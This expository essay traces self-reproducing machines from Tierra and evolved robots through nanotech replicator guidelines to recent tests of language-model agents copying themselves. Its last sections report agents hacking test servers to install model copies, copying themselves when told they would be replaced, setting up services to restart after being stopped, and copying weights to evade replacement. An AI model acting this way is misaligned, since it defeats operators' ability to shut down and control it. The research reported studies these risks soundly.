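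In November 1997 Hart found a bug that partly explained the earlier failures. It had made every organism look at the same machines, roughly the first fifteen on a list that could contain 150. After he fixed this and a few other bugs, the team started a run on sixty machines inside ATR, and for the first time the sensing cells survived long periods of evolution. The earlier failures are therefore poor evidence against Ray's idea. But the successful run used a local network, which lacked the worldwide variety that his proposal had relied on.

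Ray and Hart presented their results at an artificial life conference in 1998 under the title *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*. In a 1999 paper with the same title, they reported that the organisms had evolved a variety of ways to search the network for processor time. The clearest sign of growing complexity came in 2000, when Ray reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensing cells in some organisms had divided their work between two groups, raising the number of cell types from two to three.

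This barely met the standard Ray had set for success. He had to judge which differences between cells mattered, because software could do only part of the analysis. He called the result a "first indication" that his network could produce the kind of change seen in the Cambrian explosion. He also wrote that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments", and that nobody yet knew whether it could come anywhere near evolution in nature.

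The project seems to have faded out without a formal end. According to *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications*, he and Hart published another chapter on the network organisms in 2003, and from 2004 most of his papers on evolution were about simulated snake-like robots. The permanent reserve on thousands of computers had not appeared by March 2004, when *Welcome to the Tierra home page* lists the last release of the software, including the network version.

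## Evolved robots and proposals to restrict self-reproducing hardware

The snake-like robots in Ray's later papers existed only in simulation. Other researchers had been evolving controllers for real robots since the early 1990s. Unlike Tierra organisms, these robots could collide with physical objects, but they could not copy themselves.

### Controllers evolved on real robots

Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff of the University of Sussex began with simulated robots, but realistic vision was too hard to simulate, so they built a real robot. *Seeing the Light* (1994) described it as a cylinder 150 millimeters across that hung from a frame. Motors on the frame moved it as if it had two wheels, and a camera pointed down at a tilted mirror that turned to face the way the robot was heading. A nearby computer ran the controller, a neural network of simple linked units. Evolution determined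 how the units were linked and which three circular patches of the camera's image the network received.

Each generation had 30 controllers. A program tested each one for about three minutes and returned the robot to its starting point between trials, so a generation took about an hour and a half. The tasks were simple, such as approaching a target. Some controllers could handle more general versions of the task they had evolved for. But controllers that worked well by day failed at night under artificial light, and vice versa, so the team eventually shielded the robot from daylight.

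Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, used Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 millimeters across that weighed 70 grams. It drove around a closed corridor 8 to 12 centimeters wide and sensed the walls with eight infrared sensors. A cable connected it to a workstation a few rooms away, which ran the neural networks and bred new ones. The workstation scored each network with this formula:

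score = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of whichever sensor is closest to a wall. All three run from 0 to 1. A robot with V = 0.8, Δv = 0.04 and i = 0.1 scores 0.8 × (1 − √0.04) × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.58. Because the terms multiply, a robot that stands still or presses against a wall scores zero. The middle term penalizes spinning on the spot at full speed, which would otherwise have scored well. Floreano and Mondada reported that the best evolved networks were more efficient than comparable ones designed by people.

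The only hazards in their account of the equipment were to the robot. They wrote that most robots on the market would have broken down under weeks of continuous testing, while Khepera kept working even though it spent much of that time crashing into walls. They also discussed the limits of computer simulations, in which an experimenter can control and repeat everything, and said that people who wanted autonomous machines would have to give up the "obsession of controlling and replicating every possible accident". The remark sounds alarming out of context, but they were not arguing against safety precautions.

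Both robots were contained anyway, for practical reasons, since one hung from a frame and the other was on a cable. In both experiments, only data on an ordinary computer evolved. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada later evolved a network that periodically took Khepera back to a battery charger. This made the robot less dependent on people for energy, but no closer to reproducing.

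### Circuits that used their surroundings

Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small cells. Data in the chip's memory sets what each cell computes and which neighbors it connects to, so software can change the circuit almost instantly. The task in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) was to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. The circuit had 100 cells and no clock. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated, and many people thought the task was impossible.

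Thompson's computer started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing a circuit. It loaded each string into the chip, tested the circuit for five seconds and bred the next 50 strings mainly from the better ones. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson fixed the outputs of cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. He thought they probably influenced their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields. The circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when he put a light bulb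 near the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

In a 2002 paper, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell described Layzell's attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors joined by programmable switches. The target was 25,000 cycles a second, and ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably, because they had become radio receivers. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, picking up signals from computers in the laboratory. The circuits amplified these signals, which were steady enough to pass for oscillation during the two-millisecond test.

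Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. Some of the working oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a connection to ground, and they failed without it.

Thompson mentioned safety only to say that no arrangement of the cells could damage the chip, and Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve. Their results still bear on containment, because people who isolate a machine can close only the channels they know about, and these circuits used channels nobody had planned for. The radio signals were also a leak from the computers that produced them, which were not supposed to transmit anything.

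The circuits were a long way from escaping, however. They received signals, but evolution did not reward them for sending any. A self-reproducing program that transmitted itself by radio would need a receiver that ran whatever it picked up, and ordinary computers don't run stray radio noise. Tricks like these also transferred badly, so a program that depended on the quirks of one room would not spread far beyond it. When Layzell replaced the transistors in an oscillator with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Thompson's best circuit lost about 7% of its score when he moved it to another part of the same chip, although further evolution restored perfect performance within 100 generations.

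### GOLEM: robots that a computer designed

In August 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University published "Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms" in the journal *Nature* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000). They pointed out that living things control their own reproduction, while teams of engineers still designed and built robots at considerable expense. Their project, GOLEM (Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro-Mechanics), was meant to automate that work.

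A computer program generated bodies made of plastic bars and motors that push and pull them, tested the bodies in simulation, and kept and varied those that moved best. A machine then made the best bodies in plastic directly from the program's designs. According to *Embodied evolution*, a project paper that reviewed earlier work of this kind, the only manual step was snapping the motors into place. But people had also made the motors and the fabricating machine. The finished robots could crawl across a table but could not design, make or assemble anything.

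The robots alarmed some people. *Science Fiction or reality*, published in September 2000 by the University of Virginia student newspaper The Cavalier Daily, compared them to Frankenstein's monster and the Terminator. Paul Humphreys, who chaired the philosophy department, told the newspaper that they were like "plastic cockroaches", harmless for now but perhaps harder to contain later. The newspaper also reported that he saw the project as a giant leap forward for robotics. Michael Gorman, an engineering professor, thought the name GOLEM hinted at unintended consequences, since the golem of Jewish folklore was a clay servant that became dangerous. The computer scientist Worthy Martin was calmer, saying that evolutionary programs were "actually very old technology".

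The article also raised a misplaced fear that the method could help people make biological weapons. Making a plastic body from a computer design has little to do with making a living virus. Humphreys made a better point, that the important step was moving a machine from inside the computer to the outside. A body in a simulation is only data, much like one of Tierra's organisms, and the fabricating machine turned it into an object. But the object had no offspring, so if one had crawled out of the laboratory, there would have been only one robot to find, and it would have stopped when its power ran out.

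### The robot in the car park

In June 2002 the British press reported that a robot named Gaak had escaped from Magna, a science center in Rotherham. Gaak was one of several wheeled robots in a public show. "Predator" robots chased "prey" robots for energy, and software bred new controllers from the more successful ones. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist in charge, said he had left Gaak unattended for about fifteen minutes. It got out of its enclosure and reached the entrance to the car park, where a visitor nearly drove over it.

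The account came from a man with an exhibition to promote, so it is best treated as an anecdote. Even if every detail is right, it is mostly evidence of a poor fence. A robot that keeps moving and steers around obstacles will eventually find a gap, even without any desire to leave. Gaak could not copy itself, so the escape ended when someone carried it back inside.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The first detailed proposals to restrict self-reproducing hardware came from people interested in molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical ability to build products with molecular precision. Eric Drexler, who did most to popularize the idea, had warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny self-copying machines might spread like pollen and destroy the living world. This became known as the "gray goo" problem.

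The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found, held a workshop on the subject in Monterey, California, in February 1999. It published the resulting rules on 14 June 2000, with the announcement *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). The strictest rule in the *Foresight Guidelines* is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The institute only discouraged evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems and mutation outside sealed laboratories.

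Some suggested safeguards make a replicator depend on something that nature does not supply. It might need an artificial "vitamin", a fuel or ingredient that exists only in the factory. It might also receive its building instructions by radio or some other broadcast. Unlike von Neumann's machine, a replicator that depends on broadcasts has no description of itself to pass on, so it stops copying itself if the broadcasts stop.

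For machines that do carry a description, the institute recommended encrypting it so that any copying error would turn the whole description into nonsense. Ray had designed Tierra's language to help programs survive mutations. Encryption is meant to do the opposite, so that almost no mutant could work. It is a sensible defense against accidental evolution, though it does not stop people from changing the design.

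The institute wanted developers to adopt the rules voluntarily, and suggested cheaper insurance for those who did. It did not endorse a treaty, arguing that a ban that worked 99.99% of the time would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. That is a fair objection to relying on a ban alone, but it applies even more strongly to voluntary rules, which a reckless developer can ignore without breaking any law. The institute said future versions of the rules might become legally enforceable.

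In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of safety standards, including standards for self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle, who had helped to draft the guidelines, regretted the change in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious" but noted that people could relax them later, as biologists had done with their rules on recombinant DNA.

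### Freitas's moratorium

In April 2000, Robert Freitas of the nanotechnology company Zyvex published the first attempt to calculate how fast gray goo could spread. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) considered machines that would eat living things for their carbon and energy.

His smallest plausible replicator had about 70 million atoms and copied itself in about 100 seconds. The carbon in the living world has about 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> times the mass of one such machine. In the fastest kind of exponential growth, the replicators' total mass grows by a factor of e (about 2.718) every copying time. Since the natural logarithm of 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> is about 76, a single machine's descendants could use up all that carbon in about 76 copying times, or a little over two hours.

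That calculation leaves out several physical limits. Machines released in one place and carried by the wind would need about a month to cover the Earth, although releasing them in many places at once could shorten this. Heat is harder to avoid, because breaking down and rebuilding so much material releases a great deal of energy, and fast replicators would produce hot spots that satellites could detect. Freitas estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. He concluded that people who kept watch could detect every kind of outbreak he examined early enough to respond.

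He recommended satellite surveillance, research on defenses, and an immediate international moratorium on artificial life experiments in non-biological hardware. He defined "artificial life" here as "autonomous foraging replicators", machines that find their own materials and copy themselves without help. He excluded purely biological systems, which already had their own rules, and software simulations, which he called "essential preparatory work" that should continue.

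Under this definition, the moratorium would have interrupted very little existing research. Freitas was trying to stop a kind of experiment that no one could do yet. Khepera and Thompson's circuit did not copy themselves, and neither did the GOLEM robots that appeared four months later. Tierra's programs did copy themselves, but they were software.

The distinction between hardware and software makes sense if it is based on the kind of damage each can do. A program uses memory and processor time when it copies itself, while a foraging machine uses up material, which in the worst case would include plants and animals. But software is more likely to escape, because it needs only a computer that will run it, and the internet offers millions of nearly identical ones. A machine has to find energy and every chemical element it needs, and Freitas himself estimated that a shortage of sulfur alone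 could make some designs take up to 41 times longer to copy themselves. His distinction is therefore based on the severity of the worst outcome rather than the likelihood of an escape, and the moratorium would not have covered the worm of 1988.

Simulations exempt from Freitas's moratorium could also help produce a dangerous physical replicator. Freitas thought that such replicators were very unlikely to arise purely by accident, but that deliberate artificial life experiments might produce them, "perhaps by employing genetic algorithms", which are programs that evolve designs. These programs can run entirely in simulation, where his exemption would allow them. GOLEM then showed that a design evolved in simulation could become a physical object with little human help. Building the replicator would still violate the moratorium, so this does not defeat the exemption, but the moratorium could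 offer protection only at the building stage, after the design already existed and could be copied like any other file.

The evolved radio shows another problem with using simulation as preparation. Bird and Layzell argued that a simulated organism cannot develop a truly new sense, because the experimenter has decided in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect it. That restriction is much of why simulations are safer. It also means that simulation can reveal bad designs but cannot show that a physical machine is safe, since a replicator that behaved well in a simulation could still do something unexpected in the real world.

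Some people who took gray goo seriously also criticized the moratorium. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, discussed it in a message to an internet mailing list, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He thought that calling for a moratorium so early would attract bad publicity and risk a ban on all nanotechnology, and he preferred the institute's voluntary guidelines. He also agreed with Hal Finney, another list member, that Freitas had matched crude attackers against extremely advanced defenders. Freitas imagined defensive machines that inspected every cell of every plant and animal about once a year, and Finney thought gray goo could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone knew how to build such a system. This is a serious weakness in the reassuring half of Freitas's paper. If anything, it strengthens his case for caution, although it doesn't show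 that a moratorium was the right form of caution.

### "Replication is nothing new"

Four years later Freitas and Merkle responded more calmly to public fears. People have lived with replicators for thousands of years, they wrote, including horses, insects, bacteria and other people. Farming, baking, cheesemaking and winemaking all depend on them. In 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly began using engineered bacteria to make human insulin. Freitas and Merkle saw "every reason to expect this success to continue".

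The examples show that people can make good use of things that copy themselves, and that self-reproduction alone is not a reason to ban something. They are weaker evidence that people can control a new replicator. The same list includes viruses, which nobody has completely controlled. Drexler made this point in 1986, in a passage that Freitas quoted: "We have trouble enough controlling viruses and fruit flies." Cows and yeast also face predators, infections and competitors, whereas a machine made of diamond-like material might have no natural enemies.

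Freitas and Merkle wanted governments to outlaw any physical replicator that was not "inherently safe". A replicator failed this test if it could evolve or if it competed with living things for resources. Freitas had earlier proposed a temporary ban on a whole class of experiments, but the new ban would be permanent and apply to dangerous designs. It also went further than the Foresight Guidelines, which only discouraged evolution.

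By 2006 the guidelines had changed emphasis. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, wrote that molecular manufacturing did not need autonomous replicators. Specialized machines could work together in a factory, and any one of them would be as inert outside it as a light bulb out of its socket. This removed the main commercial reason for building autonomous replicators, but someone could still build them as weapons, a possibility Jacobstein took seriously despite the difficulty.

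### How far self-reproducing robots have come

Researchers have built physical machines that copy themselves, but only with a great deal of help. In 1967 the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a self-reproducing machine needs from outside itself, including energy, raw materials, tools and ready-made parts. A machine with a simpler frame is more independent. A robot that makes another robot by joining four finished modules needs a very elaborate frame, because somebody has to manufacture the modules.

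*More Recent Developments* describes a series of such machines, from magnetic blocks to programmable robotic units. Most make exact copies. Some could in theory pass on mutations, but copying is slow and requires very specialized surroundings, so significant evolution was still far off around 2020. 3D printers at that time could not make a complete robot unaided, since a robot needs motors, electronics and a power source as well as a body.

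Work on evolving physical robots has mostly kept the builder separate from the robots it builds. In 2015 Fumiya Iida of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues reported a "mother" robot that assembled "children" from one to five plastic cubes with a small motor inside. It tested how well they crawled and used the best as a starting point for the next generation. The fittest children in the last generation moved twice as fast as the fittest in the first. The children were too simple to build anything themselves, so no more could be made once the mother was switched off.

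Iida defended the research in *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* by arguing that engineers build technology piece by piece and understand why it works, so evolving robots "will always be" under control. But he had also written that the child robots surprised his team with unusual designs, and that he saw no reason why future children could not become mothers. The machine he described was safe because the children could not reproduce and people supplied the cubes. Those hardware limits are not enough to support his claim about all future machines.

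Evolving robots in the real world has also been slow for practical reasons. Robohub's *The Triangle of Life*, an article about a 2013 proposal for robots that would be born, learn and reproduce in a real environment, called such work "ferociously hard". It reported that one project, in which small robots joined together into larger ones, had only three types of module and a handful of modules to combine.

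In 2025 a Columbia University group that included Lipson described robots made of magnetic bars. The robots could grow and repair themselves by adding more bars, including some taken from other robots. What Zuse called the frame was still large, because people made the bars, each with its own motor and battery.

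## Forecasts of reasoning machines that reproduce, and later tests

In 1990, Farmer and Belin forecast that artificial organisms would reproduce, redesign their own offspring and eventually think at least as well as people. This is far more ambitious than robots that join finished bars or cubes together.

### When would computers match the brain?

Farmer and Belin first tried to estimate when computer hardware would match the human brain, because hardware progress was easier to predict. They assumed that a brain has about 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, each handling 100 bits a second and storing 100 bits. By these figures, the brain processes about 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second and stores about 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or 125 gigabytes. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years. If that continued, computers would reach the brain's level by about 2025.

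They admitted that their figure for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but with computer power growing a thousandfold every twenty years, such an error would shift the forecast by only about twenty years. If the brain is a thousand times more powerful than they assumed, computers catch up in about 2045. If it is a thousand times less powerful, they catch up in about 2005.

The date is much more sensitive to the rate of growth. The 35 years between 1990 and 2025 allow 17.5 doublings at one every two years. If each doubling took three years, the same growth would take 52.5 years, and the date would slip to about 2042. A moderate slowdown in the computer industry would therefore shift the date almost as much as a thousandfold mistake about the brain.

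Farmer and Belin did not think life required anything like a brain, and they thought the computers of 1990 might already be powerful enough to simulate a bacterium's essential information processing. They considered software the harder problem, because they wanted programs that could learn from experience, write other programs and pursue goals in situations nobody had fully described in advance. They expected artificial life to "fully emerge" by the middle of the twenty-first century if this took only a few conceptual breakthroughs, but thought it could arrive much later if it took a long series of specialized discoveries.

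### Organisms that redesign themselves

Farmer and Belin thought the most important change would be in how evolution worked. In Darwinian evolution, animals do not inherit what their parents learned or the muscles their parents built up. The French naturalist Lamarck wrongly believed that they did, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Farmer and Belin thought that culture does evolve in roughly this way, because people pass on what they have learned. Cultural evolution had taken people from early language to the Moon in perhaps fifty thousand years.

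An artificial organism's design would exist in a form that computers could read and change. People would change it at first, for commercial reasons, much as engineers revise car blueprints. Organisms that became intelligent enough could later change their own designs. Farmer and Belin expected evolution to become extremely rapid because a designer can make a large change in one step instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

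This could avoid brittleness, as Kumar and colleagues later showed with a language model that rewrote Core War programs, although the model did not rewrite itself. But the rapid phase can begin only after someone produces intelligent software. Tierra's organisms could not have started it, and Farmer and Belin did not explain how blind evolution would produce organisms that could.

Farmer and Belin thought economic incentives made artificial life unavoidable. A NASA study group had already considered machines that would mine aluminum on the Moon and build copies of themselves, and concluded that 100 metric tons of equipment would be enough to start. Farmer and Belin expected economic and political pressure to make artificial organisms more sophisticated until they processed information as well as people or better. They wrote that this "may engender competition with humans".

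Farmer and Belin concluded that artificial life could be either the ugliest disaster on Earth or humanity's most beautiful creation. In their worst case, armies would have self-reproducing war machines that might be impossible to dismantle, even if everyone agreed to, so they wanted treaties before anyone built such weapons. Their assurance that responsible researchers contained their programs did not cover this case, because an army would build its machines for use outside the laboratory. In the best case, artificial organisms would be wiser than people. Farmer and Belin compared humanity to the parents in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, who are proud of their children's future but sad that they cannot share it.

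Farmer and Belin wrote that shunning artificial life "without deeper consideration" reflected a "shallow anthropocentrism", a habit of treating humanity as the center of everything. They pointed out that no species lasts forever, but that doesn't give people a reason to create their own replacement. The charge of anthropocentrism also doesn't apply to someone who has considered the risks carefully and still rejects artificial life. Farmer and Belin acknowledged that they were being deliberately provocative and that their vision might be wrong.

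### Machines as children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was more willing to welcome successors. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) estimated the brain's power from the retina. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as well as a retina does, and scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. If the units are comparable, his figure is ten times Farmer and Belin's, and at their rate of growth computers would make up the difference in less than seven years. The two estimates were not independent, because Farmer and Belin had drawn on an earlier book of his.

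Moravec expected general-purpose robots with the abilities of reptiles between 2000 and 2010, followed by robots comparable to mammals, then to primates and, between 2030 and 2040, to people. These last robots could carry out orders such as "make more robots" or "make a smarter robot." He thought humanity might then have produced a "worthy successor."

He did not think this was safe. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI risk by lukeprog (2012), quotes Moravec as writing in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but that people had "very little choice". He expected that a culture that did not grow quickly would eventually fall to some other danger, such as an asteroid or a deadly virus. By 1993 he wanted to build something like the whole of corporate law, including human rights, into robot-run companies, and have law-abiding companies suppress any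 that went wrong. Superintelligent machines that could grow without limit would have to live in space, as would people who chose to turn themselves into such machines.

This is containment by law and distance, and it depends on the machines on Earth keeping their built-in laws and those in space staying away. Moravec expected the laws to matter less and less to machines that had left Earth and were redesigning themselves. He suggested that Earth's companies might have to defend the planet if those machines became a threat. He also thought the machines would spread more by rebuilding themselves than by reproducing, so a rule against only self-reproduction would miss much of what he described.

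Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a founder of artificial intelligence research, borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children". In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered yes, but added that "they will be our children." He expected people to replace more and more of their bodies and brains with machinery, until it made little sense to speak of "us" and "them".

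Minsky still warned that people had to take care with anything that could reproduce, including themselves. He noted that a molecular machine that took a week to copy itself could have a billion copies in less than a year (thirty doublings, or about thirty weeks, would be enough). His optimism about the machines depended heavily on calling them "children", a comparison that is reassuring only if they would carry on something people value.

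The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) doubted in *Technological Singularity* that confinement would work, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually escape.

### Joy's call to give up some research

Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, the company that had hired Shimomura to review Tierra's security. Reading Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had alarmed him. In April 2000, the month of Freitas's moratorium proposal, Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier technologies because they could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He thought that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and that a robot species that made evolved copies of itself would then be only a small step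 away.

He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that were too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions, and the later treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that compliance would be harder to verify for technologies with large commercial markets. Inspectors would need access to companies' secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report violations.

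Freitas wanted to stop experiments with machines that foraged and copied themselves. Joy's proposal was much broader and vaguer. He did not identify which robotics research people should abandon, and a control program for a factory robot might also be useful in a robot that built other robots.

Joy was less worried about software. He had spent much of his career working on computer networks, and he thought uncontrolled copying there could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. But software can do physical damage if people depend on the computer it disables. In 1994, Bontchev had already described how a virus on a hospital computer might kill a patient.

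Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these technologies were inevitable and that people should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The biological weapons treaty is some evidence against inevitability, since governments agreed to give up a dangerous technology. But that technology was a weapon, and few companies had expected to make money from it.

Joy and Moravec had similar expectations of the future but disagreed about whether people should accept machine successors. Joy based his forecasts largely on those of Moravec and Kurzweil, so any mistakes in theirs also weakened his case for giving up research now.

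### What the forecasts got wrong

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. Nvidia rates its A100 chip, released in 2020, at about 300 trillion low-precision operations per second, more than either Farmer and Belin or Moravec thought a brain needed. Nobody knows whether operations per second measure what a brain does.

The forecasts were less accurate about where the software would come from. Reasoning programs came mainly from language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing, rather than from populations of replicators competing for memory. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, learned from 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in one network to reduce its errors at a task the engineers have set. The network does not copy itself or have to survive during training, so the process is almost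 the opposite of open-ended evolution.

Farmer and Belin listed programs modeled on neurons among the promising approaches, and they were right that software would have to learn and write other software. They thought the central problem of artificial life was probably how to make self-copying patterns robust enough to evolve, and they expected the solution to come from the same kind of advances that artificial intelligence needed. But programs learned to reason before anyone had solved that problem.

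Moravec got the order wrong. He expected robots to learn to see and move first, and later robots to understand language partly through physical experience, but language models learned to write and reason without bodies.

The prediction that machines would help to design their successors has proved more accurate. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) notes that language models already write code and training data for other language models. Companies still decide which models to train and run, so this is closer to the early stage that Farmer and Belin described, in which people control the redesign.

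### Copying on request

Engineers routinely copy language models, but a model that copies itself would be closer to what the forecasters had in mind. The tests involve agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands on a computer. To copy itself, an agent has to transfer the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the connecting software, then get both running, but it doesn't need to understand the weights.

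OpenAI and Google had tested their own models on parts of this task and reported that the models could do little of it. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai then tried the whole task with two models whose weights anyone could download (*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, 2024). They told each agent to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and let it work without human help. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five.

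Each of the two agents started in a folder that contained its own weights and software, on a machine with room for two copies, and had permission to run commands, so it didn't have to break into anything. The task was still not trivial. In one failed trial, an agent shut down the program running its own model because it suspected that the program was in the way.

In the team's next study, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the agents had to move to a separate virtual machine. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded in seven. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in three. The experimenters prepared the target machine and supplied the login details, and each agent's folder included scripts for starting its model. To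 make the task harder, the experimenters left some necessary software off the installation list.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) divided self-replication into separate skills, such as obtaining computers, extracting model weights and keeping a copy running. Air, Volkov and colleagues report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

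A model that succeeds on only 7% of single tries would pass, because its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or about 52%. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model is close to self-replication, which also requires completing every step in the same attempt. An agent with an independent 50% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only about 6% of the time.

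Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together. They told agents to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model and its software. They gave each server one easily exploited flaw and no defenses. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not copy themselves because their weights are on company servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

| Agent's model | What it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
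|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

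Air and colleagues left out refusals because they were measuring ability. The last column is more relevant to what would happen if someone simply gave these agents the order, although a determined person could reword a request that an agent had refused. The rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, but the 81% is how often Claude Opus 4.6 installed another company's model, not how often it copied itself.

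They also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three rented machines in succession, each in a different country, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The experimenters had prepared the machines and given each one the address of the next. Each copy attacked only one target, so the number of copies grew by one at a time instead of doubling as in the worked example of the recall argument. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, excluding refusals, the second copying step succeeded in 9% of runs and the third in 6%.

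The size of these programs would limit a real outbreak. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes. That is more than 13 million times the upper end of Spafford's 1994 range for typical viruses. The model ran on a specialized chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which most computers lack. Hintze thinks the resources needed to run current models would make secret spreading easy to detect, though better hardware and software could change this.

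Companies now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules than before. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated it as grounds for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases. Neither change means that models have become worse at replicating themselves, and the newest results suggest they have become better.

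### Copying nobody asked for

The agents in these tasks were told to copy themselves, so the success rates measure their ability to do so and don't show how often they would do it without being told.

The 2025 study by Pan and colleagues included one case in which the agent was not told to copy itself. The researchers told the agent, in a file, that a new system would replace it and that the old one would be shut down permanently. They then asked it to keep the system operating and preserve its ongoing work during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another machine. Copying was one way to carry out the request, so this is weaker evidence of spontaneous copying than it seems. The team described a successful run but did not report a success rate.

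In another scenario, they told the agent to prevent anyone from stopping its program. It set up a background service that restarted the program whenever they stopped it. This is relevant to whether people can switch off an agent, but here the agent was following instructions.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), researchers argued that success at copying is not the same as risk. They tested more than 20 agents under realistic working pressures and concluded that significant risks were widespread. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers. But ordinary cluster-management software also starts extra copies of a program when demand rises. An agent that does this too often wastes resources and may crash the system, but it has not necessarily tried to escape.

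Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Together, these results make unprompted copying plausible in tests designed to encourage it, but they don't measure how often it happens in everyday use.

### Why copying is not evolution

An agent that copies its weights makes an exact copy. Hintze points out that this is replication without evolution, because there are no inherited differences for selection to act on. A copying error could produce a variant, but ordinary computers make very few.

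Hintze also built language models that could evolve. The largest had about 1.2 million parameters, tiny by current standards. When given a fixed phrase, one of these models produced a text of 1,791 characters. The computer ran this text as a program, which trained a new model to produce the same text. Like von Neumann's description, the text served both as instructions and as something to copy. Because the model chose each character partly at random, some copies contained errors.

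Over three generations, 43 of 60 copies were exact. The other 17 had errors, all fatal, much as Ray, Farmer and Belin would have expected of ordinary code. Hintze then added about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer copied but did not execute. An error in a comment did no harm, and all 20 of the altered model's offspring inherited it. In later experiments, selection improved the small models.

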